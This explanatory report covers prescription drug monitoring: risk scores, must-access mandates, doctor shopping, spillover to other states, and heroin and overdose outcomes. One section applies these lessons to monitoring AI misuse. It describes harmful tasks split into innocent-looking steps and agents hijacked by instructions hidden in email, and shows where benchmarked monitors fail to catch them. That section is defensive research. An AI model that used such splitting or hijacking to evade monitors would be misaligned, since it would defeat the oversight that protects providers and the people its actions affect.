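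A risk score can be accurate without helping patients. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that nobody had tested NarxCare's effect on patients. The published studies covered small groups in three states and found the Overdose Risk Score about as good as simple red-flag rules. The paper contrasts NarxCare with STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration tested on more than 1.1 million patients and then evaluated in randomized studies. Several of the researchers worked for the department that built STORM, but they also report that it predicts less well for older, female and non-white veterans.

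*CTN-0138* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned trial of a similar tool in pharmacies. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, a policy group asked the US Food and Drug Administration in 2023 to take NarxCare off the market, and the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds. US regulators have not settled whether NarxCare should stay on the market.

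### Judging AI requests one at a time or together

An AI provider can judge the text of requests as well as count them. Request classifiers judge each prompt or answer separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It starts with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the AI model has already computed while processing the prompt. If the probe's score is very low or very high, the system accepts that result. Otherwise, a full language model judges the prompt.

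This makes it affordable to check every prompt. One combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Cyberattacks are still hard for any classifier to detect because security professionals send very similar prompts.

Other monitors combine signs of possible misuse across a record of use. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's classifiers look for espionage or data extortion campaigns across many requests.

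The earlier example of an intruder who spreads 60 requests over six accounts shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an intruder, and each of these requests is 1.2 times as likely to come from an intruder as from an honest administrator. Ten requests in one account multiply the odds that the customer is an intruder by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, which raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.6%. If the provider links the accounts, the 60 requests multiply the odds by 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000, which raises the probability to 98%.

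That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every request as independent. An administrator moving a database to a new server might send all 60 requests for the same innocent reason. A monitor that ignored this would assign a higher probability of misuse with each request, even though the administrator was doing nothing wrong.

### A test of seventeen monitors

Researchers have studied filters much more than monitoring after a system is in use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such monitoring "largely underexplored" in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) is one of the broadest tests so far, with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into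 steps that look innocent separately. Others are harmless, so the researchers could count false positives.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flagged the transcript when the score reached a chosen limit. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The researchers also recorded whether the first flag was well timed, meaning it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but no later than the step that completed the task. These are the results on the split tasks for four monitors that used the same language model.

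| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Monitors with the history missed between 4% and 7% of the harmful transcripts, compared with 22% for the monitor without it. But even the best monitor timed its first flag well in only half the cases. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

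How much this matters depends on what the flag does. If it stops the agent automatically, an early flag interrupts a customer who hasn't yet done anything harmful. If it only queues the account for review, flagging it a few messages early does little harm, and a late flag is worse because the stolen data may already be gone.

The monitor that judged the purpose of the conversation failed to detect when somebody else had hijacked the agent, for example with an instruction hidden in an email. Its AUC on this task was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985. A provider that monitors accounts also needs to avoid counting a hijacked agent's harmful action against the account, because the account holder is the victim.

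On most of the language models tested, monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider judging the customer might well disagree, since ten refused requests for help with a break-in are a good reason to look at an account.

The benchmark tests one transcript at a time, so it can't measure how well a monitor would link the intruder's six accounts or judge them together. A single language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools. The benchmark also doesn't test monitors against people trying to evade them. The researchers warn against taking the high AUCs as evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

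### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Unlike precision, AUC doesn't reflect how many honest users there are, because it compares one misuser with one honest user. Suppose an AI provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) belong to misusers. Its monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else.

The monitor flags 900 misusers and 9,990 honest accounts (1% of 999,000). Of the 10,890 flagged accounts, 900 belong to misusers, so the precision is 8.3%. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the limit in the benchmark, the monitor flags 99,900 honest accounts and the precision falls to 0.9%.

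The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With the 0.7% that McDonald and Carlson estimated for doctor shoppers, the same monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 39%. A provider can raise precision by looking first where misuse is more common. Suppose it examines 10,000 accounts linked to a banned customer, and 5% belong to misusers. The monitor would flag 450 misusers and 95 honest users, a precision of 83%.

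A provider could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it may then miss many cases. Epic's score wrongly flagged only about 0.35% of the patients who had no opioid event, yet only 7% of the patients it flagged had one, and it missed more than nine out of ten of the patients who did.

False positives also accumulate when a monitor checks each conversation separately. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations at random, a customer who has 20 conversations has an 18% chance of at least one flag. At a 10% error rate, the chance is 88%. A provider therefore can't treat one flagged conversation as a flag on the whole account. In practice, the errors will cluster on some customers, such as a professional security tester whose work may set off the monitor every day.

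### When a second review helps

The usual remedy is to have someone check the flags before acting on them. Suppose a second reviewer examines the 10,890 flagged accounts and upholds 90% of the flags on misusers and 5% of the flags on honest users.

| | After the monitor | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Honest users flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 8.3% | about 62% |

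This is a large improvement, though 190 of the 1,000 misusers now go undetected instead of 100. At ten minutes per account, the reviews take 1,815 hours, or roughly a year for one full-time employee. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 10%, there would be more than nine times as many accounts to review, and precision after review would be only 14%.

The 62% assumes that the second review is independent, meaning that an account that misled the monitor is no more likely than any other to mislead the reviewer. This is seldom true, since accounts are sent to the reviewer because they look suspicious, and the reviewer usually sees the same evidence as the monitor.

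The NarxCare manual tells clinicians to check the prescription record before relying on a score, but the Overdose Risk Score comes entirely from that record. If the software has mistakenly merged two patients, the record will show too many prescribers, and the same error will affect the score. In Google DeepMind's system, the probe and the language model likewise judge the same prompt. At Anthropic, an automated flag can lead an approved employee to read a customer's stored conversations, but the employee may have no more information than the software had about who is typing.

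Using a different language model for the second review may not help much either, because both models can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Monitors built on most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested overreacted to refused requests.

Even a modest amount of shared error sharply lowers precision. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,990 honest users are security testers whose logs look just like an intruder's, and the reviewer wrongly upholds the flags on 60% of them and on 5% of the others. About 1,600 honest users then remain flagged instead of 500, and precision falls from 62% to 34%.

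A reviewer can do better than the monitor by gathering evidence it didn't have. A doctor can examine the patient or phone the previous prescriber. An AI provider can ask a security tester for the contract that authorizes the work, then call the client on a number the provider found independently. A forged contract might fool someone who only reads the file, but the call would reveal that the client has never heard of the tester.

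## Whether prescribers acted on the records, and what happened to doctor shopping

A prescription database can reduce doctor shopping only if someone looks at the patient's record before prescribing or dispensing. Most doctors didn't look until state laws required them to. Doctor shopping and prescribing then both fell, but much of the drop in prescribing may have happened because checking was inconvenient, not because of what doctors found in the records.

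### Few doctors used voluntary databases

Buchmueller and Carey report that a year after Florida set up a voluntary program, fewer than one in ten of its physicians had created a login, even though the state's opioid problem was well known. Two years after Rhode Island let prescribers search its database, officials estimated that they searched it for only 10% of prescriptions. Doctors complained about the paperwork and said that prescription histories were hard to interpret. Some states had given doctors immunity from prosecution for not checking.

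New York began requiring prescribers to check the records in 2013. The number of registered users rose fourteenfold, and daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Registration also rose in Kentucky after its mandate began in July 2012. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, report that about 33% of eligible prescribers had registered a month before the mandate and close to 95% a few months after it.

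A mandate achieves less when the state can't enforce it. Minnesota requires opioid prescribers to have an account and, in most cases, to search the database before prescribing, but officials have limited power to make them comply. Sacarny, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*, followed the state's 16,378 opioid prescribers for 180 days. Four in ten never searched, and two in ten had no account. Those who never searched tended to prescribe little, but they accounted for 32% of the opioid prescriptions filled. Even among the top tenth of prescribers by volume, 8% never searched.

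### What mandates changed for Medicare patients

Buchmueller and Carey tested whether mandates reduced doctor shopping as well as increasing searches. They used insurance claims from 2007 to 2013 for a random 5% of people in the drug program of Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. The sample had about 950,000 people in each half-year, and 28% of them filled at least one opioid prescription. Ten states introduced mandates during those years, and 17 others started programs without a mandate.

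Mandates had clearer effects than voluntary programs. The voluntary programs had no measurable effect on the amount of opioids patients obtained or on the share of patients with five or more prescribers, and the share using five or more pharmacies rose slightly.

| Measure, per half-year | Share of opioid patients | Relative change under a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more prescribers | 2.3% | 8% fall |
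| Five or more pharmacies | 0.6% | 16% fall |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | 9.2% | 6% fall |
| More than seven months' supply | 8.9% | 5% fall |
| Four or more visits as a new patient | 1.3% | 14% fall |
| Very high average daily dose | 1.7% | No change |

The evidence for the 5% fall is weaker than for the others. The percentages also describe changes in small groups. An 8% fall from 2.3% is about 0.2 percentage points, which means about two fewer patients with five or more prescribers for every 1,000 people taking opioids.

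New-patient visits include those at which the doctor refused to prescribe, so their number would have risen if doctor shoppers had responded to refusals by trying more doctors. It fell, so at least some patients seem to have stopped trying, either altogether or only within Medicare. Buchmueller and Carey also found signs that some went to prescribers in other states, which the next section covers.

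Several checks support the conclusion that the mandates caused these changes. Before the mandates, doctor shopping generally followed similar trends in the two groups of states, although pharmacy shopping may have started to fall slightly before they took effect. Leaving out any one mandate state made little difference to the results. The mandates also had no effect on prescriptions for antidepressants or statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), as expected if the laws, rather than a wider change in medicine, were responsible.

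The broadest laws, which required a check for every patient in every care setting, caused the largest reductions in the quantity measures. Laws limited to certain clinics, certain drugs or suspicious patients still reduced doctor shopping.

Buchmueller and Carey also looked separately at 41,709 people who had used five or more prescribers in an earlier half-year. Among them, the mandates cut the use of five or more pharmacies by a quarter and the frequent new-patient visits by 37%. Some of this larger fall may come from how the group was chosen. In mandate states it included people who had doctor shopped before the law, and in other states people who had done so at any time. People picked for unusual behavior in one period tend to behave more normally later, so doctor shopping in the mandate states would probably have fallen somewhat even without the law.

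The mandates had no statistically significant effect on opioid poisonings. The estimated effect was a reduction, but poisonings affected only 0.2% of opioid patients in each half-year, too few to rule out chance. Buchmueller and Carey suggest that patients may have found other sources of opioids. They also suggest that some had been selling their pills, in which case a mandate could reduce diversion without making the patients any safer.

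### A voluntary program that seems to have worked

Voluntary checking went differently in the Australian state of Victoria, where the program began in April 2019 and became mandatory a year later. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*, examined records from 562 general practices. They counted patients who had received monitored drugs from four or more prescribers in 90 days, with patients taking similar drugs outside the program as a comparison group.

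When the voluntary program started, the rate fell by 3.55 patients per 1,000 relative to the comparison drugs, leaving it 15.4% below the predicted level. It kept falling over the following year. There was no further immediate drop when the mandate began, and the rate then rose slowly relative to the comparison drugs. The mandate began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so its effect is difficult to isolate.

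One likely reason for the difference from Florida is the software. In Victoria, the program a doctor uses to write prescriptions commonly shows a pop-up when a patient's record needs attention, and one click opens the record, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to visit a separate website. A red warning appears if the patient has had four prescribers in 90 days. Whether voluntary records work may therefore depend on whether they reach the doctor automatically.

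### Separating information from hassle in Kentucky

Alpert and colleagues estimated how much of the Kentucky mandate's effect on prescribing came from information in the records and how much from the hassle of checking them. They used claims from a large private insurer for 16 million emergency department visits between 2006 and 2016 and compared Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate.

Emergency departments suit this question because patients there usually can't pick a doctor who prescribes opioids generously, so a change in prescribing mostly reflects the doctors' decisions. The doctors also know little about their patients and have little time, so the information in the records and the hassle of checking them both matter more than they might in a family practice.

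The mandate reduced the share of visits followed by an opioid prescription within three days by 2.3 percentage points, from about 26%. Alpert and colleagues then divided the patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. When a patient hasn't, the doctor finds no recent opioids in the database and has no new reason to refuse. Any fall in prescribing to these patients must have another cause, which Alpert and colleagues take to be mainly the hassle of checking the database.

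Prescribing fell by 1.5 points for patients without an opioid history, by 3.5 points for patients with one, and by nearly 9 points for those who had used at least three prescribers or pharmacies. Doctors evidently used the records to some extent, since they cut back most for the patients whose records looked worst.

| | No opioid history | Opioid history |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 62% | 38% |
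| Total fall in prescribing | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Part due to hassle | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Part due to information | None | 1.9 points |

Apart from rounding, the 1.9 points are the difference between the two groups' falls in prescribing. Patients with an opioid history made only 38% of visits, so information reduced prescribing across all visits by 0.38 × 1.9, or about 0.7 points. That is 31% of the total fall of 2.3 points, and hassle accounts for the other 69%.

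This split assumes that hassle discourages doctors equally for both groups of patients with the same kind of complaint. Suppose two patients come in with back pain, and one asks for oxycodone by name. The doctor may already suspect that patient and be less willing to spend time on a check. If such patients more often have an opioid history, the method attributes some of the effect of hassle to information. Alpert and colleagues argue that such differences should be small among the patients who matter here, those to whom the doctor would have been barely willing to prescribe before the mandate.

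They also combine separate results for three groups of diagnoses, which gives a split of about 50% to 50%. But that split depends heavily on fractures and kidney stones, which made up only 6% of visits. Total prescribing for these conditions barely changed, so dividing the information effect by the total change produces a very large ratio. Adding up the percentage points for the three groups instead, and assuming that 38% of the patients in each had an opioid history, gives information a share of about 27%, close to the original 31%.

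The 69% also includes the effect of any other reason doctors had to prescribe less to patients with clean records. For example, a mandate may remind doctors that the state is watching them. Alpert and colleagues think this effect was small because the database had existed since 1999, but they can't separate it from the hassle of checking the database.

The total fall is uncertain. Prescribing in Kentucky was already declining faster than elsewhere, and the estimate is 2.3 points with an adjustment for this trend and 5.2 points without it. With only one mandate state in the comparison, the fall was also not statistically significant under the strictest test, although it was under most of the others.

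### Which patients lost prescriptions

Among patients without an opioid history, the effect of the hassle of checking records depended on the patient's condition. Prescribing fell by 4.5 percentage points for headaches, sprains, strains and low back pain, which usually don't justify an opioid, but stayed at about 65% for fractures and kidney stones, which usually do. Doctors seem to have accepted the hassle when they thought the patient clearly needed the drug.

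Alpert and colleagues conclude that hassle can improve prescribing, though it is a crude tool. They warn that making the database easier to use could partly undo this benefit. They estimate that removing the hassle entirely would increase prescribing for conditions that don't usually justify an opioid by at least 2.8 points. But they had no measure of pain, so they couldn't tell how patients fared without the drugs. They also couldn't classify the conditions in about 80% of visits as clearly suitable or unsuitable for opioids.

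Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate that searching the records takes a family doctor about 13.5 hours a year, worth $1,664.

The Kentucky result has some support from other states. Ukert and Polsky (2023), in *How Do "Must-Access" Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Address Opioid Misuse?*, used a similar comparison and found that only the broadest mandates reduced prescribing after emergency visits. The hassle of checking the record explained most of the initial decline, but the information in it explained most of the longer-term reduction. This makes sense if the hassle mainly discourages a first prescription, while the record becomes more useful once a patient has a history.

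### What happened in randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids the main weakness of comparisons between states because it assigns people to groups by chance. Black, Khor and Demirkol (2020), in *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, searched for controlled trials of prescription monitoring and found only one.

A New York insurer ran that trial to test the effect of sending doctors the information so they didn't have to look for it. *Impact of a Managed Controlled-Opioid Prescription Monitoring Program on Care Coordination* (Gonzalez and Kolbasovsky, 2012) covered 754 members who had used at least three opioid prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. For about half of them, the insurer mailed each prescriber a list of the member's opioid prescriptions, with the other prescribers' names and phone numbers. If a member in this group met the same criteria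 again in a later quarter, an addiction counselor also called the member's prescribers. Prescribers of the remaining members got only a general letter about prescription drug abuse.

Between the first month and the twelfth, the number of prescribers per member fell by 0.24 more in the group whose doctors received the lists. The number of pharmacies fell by 0.19 more and prescriptions by 0.26 more. These results suggest that information alone can work, but the evidence is fairly weak. The analysis covered only 462 members because the others lost their coverage during the year. The groups did not differ noticeably until about the twelfth month. Gonzalez and Kolbasovsky plausibly attribute the delay to slow mail and long gaps between appointments, but a difference that appears only at the last measurement could also be due to chance. The counselor's calls may also have contributed.

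Minnesota Management and Budget's *Encouraging Prescription Monitoring Program (PMP) Engagement* summarizes a later and much larger trial, in which Minnesota sent letters to some of about 12,000 prescribers. The state was concerned about patients who took opioids together with sedatives or certain nerve-pain drugs. One group of prescribers received a letter about the legal duty to check the database. A second group's letter advised against the drug combination and listed the prescriber's own patients who were taking it. A third group's letter did both, and a control group received no letter.

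The two letters that mentioned the law raised the share of prescribers who searched the database by 4.5 and 4.0 percentage points. The letter with only the advice and the list of patients did not significantly change use of the database. None of the letters significantly changed how often doctors prescribed the risky combinations. Giving doctors a list of patients therefore did not have the effect it seemed to have in New York, although the New York list showed them what other doctors had prescribed, which they were less likely to know.

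Email produced a larger increase in searching. In *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues (2025) enrolled 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who had no working account or rarely or never searched. Within 60 days, 11.8% of those who got no email had fixed the problem, for example by opening an account, compared with 25.9% of those whose email described the medical benefits of checking and 38.3% of those whose email described the law. Searching remained higher for at least seven months.

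Prescribing barely changed. Clinicians who were sent no email prescribed an average of 109 days' worth of opioids over the 60 days, and the legal email changed this by less than half a day. It also had no detectable effect on a combined measure of risky prescribing, which included high doses and overlapping prescriptions from different doctors.

This result seems to conflict with the evidence on mandates. Sacarny and colleagues suggest that risky prescribing was already less common by 2024, and that doctors who had ignored the database for years may respond less to what it contains. The legal email also led to only 0.58 extra searches per clinician in two months, so most prescriptions still went out without a check. A doctor who searches once and then goes back to prescribing as before faces little of the hassle of an enforced mandate. The trial therefore shows that reminders alone don't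 change these doctors' prescribing, but it doesn't test what would happen if Minnesota enforced its law.

### Why less doctor shopping may not mean less diversion

All of these studies measured prescriptions, prescribers or pharmacies. None followed the pills to find out who took them, so none measured diversion directly.

The number of prescribers a patient has can overstate or understate misuse. In Victoria, 96% of the episodes with four or more prescribers took place within a single clinic, and many of those patients may simply have seen whichever doctor was free. The study covered only about 55% of the practices in its area, so it missed some visits elsewhere, but patients whose doctors share an office and files are unlikely to be hiding their visits from them. But a patient with only one prescriber can still get a large supply and sell it. In the Medicare data, a third of the patients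 who obtained more than seven months' supply in half a year had only one prescriber.

Buchmueller and Carey offer some evidence that their measure reflects more than disorganized care. Medicare patients were nine times as likely to have five or more prescribers for opioids as for antidepressants, and more than 200 times as likely as for statins. If patients moving between doctors were the only cause, the differences should be much smaller. Half of the people who had an opioid poisoning had used five or more opioid prescribers in at least one half-year, compared with 18% of other opioid patients.

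Another weakness of insurance data is that they leave out drugs bought with cash. If a doctor confronts a patient about her other prescriptions and she starts paying cash, the confrontation will look like a success in the insurer's records. Gonzalez and Kolbasovsky acknowledge this problem. Buchmueller and Carey think it was minor for Medicare patients, who had little reason to pay cash in those years.

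There is strong evidence that enforced mandates make doctors check records, and fairly good evidence that broad mandates reduce prescribing and the number of patients with many prescribers. The evidence is much weaker on whether fewer pills reach people who weren't meant to have them. Few people in the national survey had most recently got their pills from more than one doctor, so even a large fall in doctor shopping might leave most misuse unaffected.

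### What hassle could mean for required checks on AI use

None of these studies involved AI, so any lesson for AI providers is an inference. The Kentucky study suggests that automated monitoring may achieve less than the mandates did. When an AI provider's software reads the company's own logs, nobody has to log in or spend time searching. This avoids the problem of unread records, but it also removes the hassle that may have caused most of the fall in prescribing. Only the smaller effect, which came from information, has a close equivalent in automated monitoring.

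The hassle of checking records also matters in AI monitoring when a person has to do it. Suppose an AI provider requires its staff to review a customer's history before granting access to security-testing tools. A busy employee may turn down a doubtful request rather than open the file. Approvals would fall, and the company might mistake this for evidence that the reviews were catching misusers.

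The company could test this with the method used in Kentucky. Suppose 90% of applicants have a clean history and 10% have earlier flags. After the review becomes compulsory, the approval rate falls by 10 percentage points for applicants with a clean history and by 30 points for those with flags, so the overall rate falls by 12 points (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30). If hassle affects both groups equally, information accounts for 2 of those points (0.1 × 20), or about a sixth. Hassle accounts for the other 10, and the applicants it affects are mostly honest customers whom the staff turned away without learning anything bad about them.

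Hassle may also be less effective at separating legitimate users from misusers when it falls on the customer. In Kentucky, doctors decided whether checking a patient's record was worth the trouble, and they kept prescribing for broken bones. A customer who faces an ID check or a long application decides based on how much he wants access. An intruder who expects to steal a valuable database may put up with more trouble than a student who wants help with a security course. The check would then discourage the student and admit the intruder, unless it also turned up a reason to refuse him.

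## How people seeking drugs adapted, and what happened to overdose deaths

A patient whose doctor finds too many prescriptions in the state's record can stop taking opioids or look for sources the record doesn't cover. Some patients went to doctors in other states, some bought other people's pills, and some turned to heroin or illegally made fentanyl. Several studies found that deaths from prescription opioids fell. But deaths from heroin and fentanyl seem to have risen at the same time, and total opioid deaths may not have fallen.

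### Crossing state lines

For many years a state's database covered little beyond the prescriptions filled in that state, so a doctor could not see what a patient had obtained across the border. Buchmueller and Carey used their Medicare data to look for patients who crossed state lines to get opioids. Because older Americans often have innocent reasons to see a doctor in another state, such as spending the winter in Florida, the researchers took the share of each person's opioid prescriptions that came from out-of-state prescribers and subtracted the same share for her other drugs. A patient who gets 30% of her opioids and 10% of her other drugs out of state scores 20 points, while a retiree who gets 40% of both in Florida scores zero.

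Must-access mandates raised this measure by about a third of a standard deviation. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so chance could plausibly explain it. It also doesn't show how many people crossed a border.

Drug shipment records provide stronger evidence. *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* (Guth and Zhang, 2021) tracked oxycodone shipments to pharmacies from 2006 to 2014, using records that manufacturers must file with the DEA. When a state gave doctors and pharmacists electronic access to patients' histories, shipments to its pharmacies fell by 5.6% of the 2006 national average. Shipments rose slightly in the counties just across the border.

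Border counties also sold more oxycodone per person than inland counties but had fewer overdose deaths, as one would expect if visitors bought pills there and took them home. The differences shrank when both neighboring states had electronic programs. Guth and Zhang cite an estimate that about 30% of doctor shoppers had opioid prescriptions from more than one state.

A similar study, *Regulation attenuation* (Avilova, 2021), reached a different conclusion. It divided counties with a program into those surrounded by other monitored counties and those with at least one unmonitored neighbor. If border crossing were common, the program should have been less effective in the second group. But opioid volume and prescription-opioid deaths fell by similar amounts in both. In unmonitored counties next to monitored ones, opioid volume fell, whereas Guth and Zhang found that it rose. Avilova suggests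 that this may have to do with many states requiring pharmacies to report sales of drugs mailed to another state.

Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, used claims from a large group of private insurers, so they could observe patients rather than counties. They counted people with at least three opioid prescribers within three months. After a state introduced an electronic program, the number whose prescribers were all in the state fell by 16.5%, regardless of what neighboring states did. The number with two or more out-of-state prescribers fell less when more neighboring states had no program.

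Some patients therefore probably did cross state lines, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they canceled out most of the programs' effect on prescribing.

### Sharing records between states

When people crossed state lines to get drugs, states responded by letting doctors search other states' databases. Guth and Zhang cite a count that found 23 states had some agreement to share data in 2014. Many of these agreements went only one way, and just two states, Michigan and Indiana, shared data with all their neighbors. Ten years later, nearly every monitoring program shared data with at least one other.

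Even when two states have agreed to share prescription records, a doctor may not see a patient's records from both. In a 2021 national survey, more than three-quarters of office-based physicians who prescribed controlled substances said they checked their state's database before prescribing one to a patient for the first time. But their participation in interstate sharing remained limited, according to *Physicians have Widespread Access to State PDMP Data*, a report from the federal office for health information technology.

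There is little evidence on whether sharing data between states works. Lin, Wang and colleagues, who studied the question in 2019, noted that doctors had called for sharing without much research to support it. The border counties offer only indirect evidence. Their differences from inland counties shrank when both states had electronic programs, at a time when most states shared no data. This suggests that part of the benefit came from each state monitoring its own pharmacies. But without sharing, a patient can fill one prescription on each side of the border, and each doctor will see only one of them.

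Better sharing of records between states could also increase heroin deaths. *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (KC, Kim and Liu, 2022) includes interstate sharing among the features of a strong mandate, along with legal enforcement, broad coverage and links to other health records. Stronger mandates reduced prescribing but increased heroin deaths. States that share records may also be stricter in other ways, so it is hard to attribute either effect to sharing. But the result is consistent with some patients buying heroin at home once they could no longer get pills in the next state.

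### Turning to other pills

Under the early programs, people switched to drugs in schedules the programs didn't record, but this became harder over time. Between 2007 and 2013, the years Buchmueller and Carey studied, nearly all programs covered Schedule III as well as Schedule II.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions* (Mallatt, 2018) found that the programs reduced oxycodone shipments by 8%, with no evidence of an effect on less commonly misused opioids, such as tramadol, morphine and methadone. If many patients had switched to these, prescriptions for them should have risen. There is little evidence on medicines that the databases don't cover.

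Other evidence also suggests that people bought or borrowed pills prescribed to someone else. Balestra and colleagues used the national drug survey, which asks people whether they have ever taken a painkiller without a prescription. After electronic programs began, the number who said yes rose by about 3%, and the number who reported ever misusing sedatives or tranquilizers rose by 5%.

Street prices rose too. On a website where buyers report what they paid, oxycodone became about 15% more expensive, morphine 18% and benzodiazepines (a common group of sedatives) 25%. The price of hydrocodone didn't change, and neither did the prices of Viagra-type drugs and Ritalin, which the researchers included to check for a general rise in prices. Prices may have risen because fewer pills were reaching the street, because more people wanted them, or both. Either way, a patient who had been buying oxycodone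 from a dealer now had more reason to consider heroin.

### Turning to heroin and fentanyl

Heroin has much the same effects on the body as oxycodone and is often cheaper. Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, interviewed 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin who misused prescription opioids or used heroin or fentanyl. Of these, 134 had started with prescription opioids, and 111 of them later moved to heroin or fentanyl.

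Many people said they needed larger doses as their bodies got used to the drug. Then, between about 2010 and 2016, doctors became less willing to prescribe or refill opioids, and street pills became scarcer and more expensive. One man's doctor cut his dose from 30 to 15 milligrams after he had taken the drug for almost a year. He thought his pain had returned, and only later realized he had been in withdrawal.

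The interviews help explain why people switched, but they can't show how common switching was. The researchers recruited through treatment centers and harm-reduction services, then through referrals from interviewees, so they were unlikely to reach someone who lost a prescription and stopped taking opioids. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues note that only a small proportion of people prescribed opioids seem to switch to heroin.

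Balestra and colleagues estimated that about 18 people started heroin for every 100 who stopped receiving opioid prescriptions because of a program. They compared the fall in the number of people receiving prescriptions with the rise in the number who had ever used heroin, which increased by 8.5% in the national drug survey after electronic programs began. The estimate could be as low as 6 or as high as 26, depending on what happened to patients without private insurance, whose prescriptions were not in the data.

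NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), a summary from the research organization that circulated the study, reports this as one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids. But the study didn't follow individuals, and some of the new heroin users may have been buying diverted pills and never had a prescription. The estimate also combines data from different periods, since the insurance claims begin in 2012 and the survey data begin about ten years earlier.

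Two other studies used the same national survey to test for a link between prescription drug monitoring programs and heroin use, and neither found a significant one. Both were among the 22 studies reviewed in *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms* (Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). One of them, by Ali (2017), measured whether people used heroin rather than whether they had just started. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 8.5% rise was itself significant only at the 10% level.

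A national average can also hide large local effects. Mallatt used police reports from 735 counties in 26 states between 2004 and 2014 and found no significant effect of monitoring programs on heroin crime overall. But in the tenth of counties with the most oxycodone per person before the programs, heroin incidents rose by 49% to 89%. Police reports are an imperfect measure of drug use, since officers who look harder for heroin will find more of it. But it makes sense that the effect would be concentrated where the most people already depended on pills.

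### What happened to deaths

*Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most recent evidence on overdose deaths, covering 2013 to 2020. Its results and those of four earlier studies look contradictory, partly because the researchers counted different deaths. In the table, "prescription-type" means drugs such as oxycodone and hydrocodone.

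| Study | What states introduced | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Guth and Zhang | Electronic access | Prescription-type opioids: 12% fall |
| Avilova | Online access for prescribers | Prescription-type opioids: fall; illicit opioids: no significant change |
| Balestra and colleagues | Electronic access | Prescription-type opioids: 7% fall; heroin and synthetic opioids: 14% rise; all opioids: no change |
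| KC and colleagues | Mandate | Heroin: 50% rise |
| Joshi and colleagues | Mandate | Prescription-type opioids: no significant change; all opioids: 15% rise |

Guth and Zhang report that programs reduced opioid deaths, but their measure leaves out deaths from heroin and fentanyl. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Balestra and colleagues, who found fewer deaths from prescription-type drugs but an offsetting rise in deaths from heroin and fentanyl. Buchmueller and Carey found no effect on opioid poisonings in their Medicare study, but they excluded heroin poisonings because there were too few to study, so their result can't show whether those rose.

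The two opposing changes that Balestra and colleagues found, a 7% fall and a 14% rise, are less certain than they may seem. The researchers reshuffled the programs' starting dates among the states 1,000 times and treated the results as significant because the shuffled data rarely produced changes as large. But by the more usual method, neither change would be significant, because the margins of error are about 10 percentage points either way for the fall and 18 points for the rise.

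Their hospital data show the same pattern. Across 2,973 hospitals, admissions for prescription opioid poisoning fell by 6.7% after electronic programs began, admissions for heroin poisoning rose by 7.6%, and the total barely changed. These results have smaller margins of error, but the researchers calculated those margins as if each hospital were independent, even though all the hospitals in a state share the same program.

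The 50% rise in heroin deaths that KC and colleagues found is the largest effect in the table, equal to 6.37 extra deaths per million people each year, or about 64 in a state of ten million. Over the same period, mandates reduced opioid prescriptions by 6.1%. The rise in deaths was not statistically significant in states with less dependence on painkillers beforehand, less heroin available or better access to addiction treatment. Access to treatment matters most for policy because a state can expand it before restricting prescriptions.

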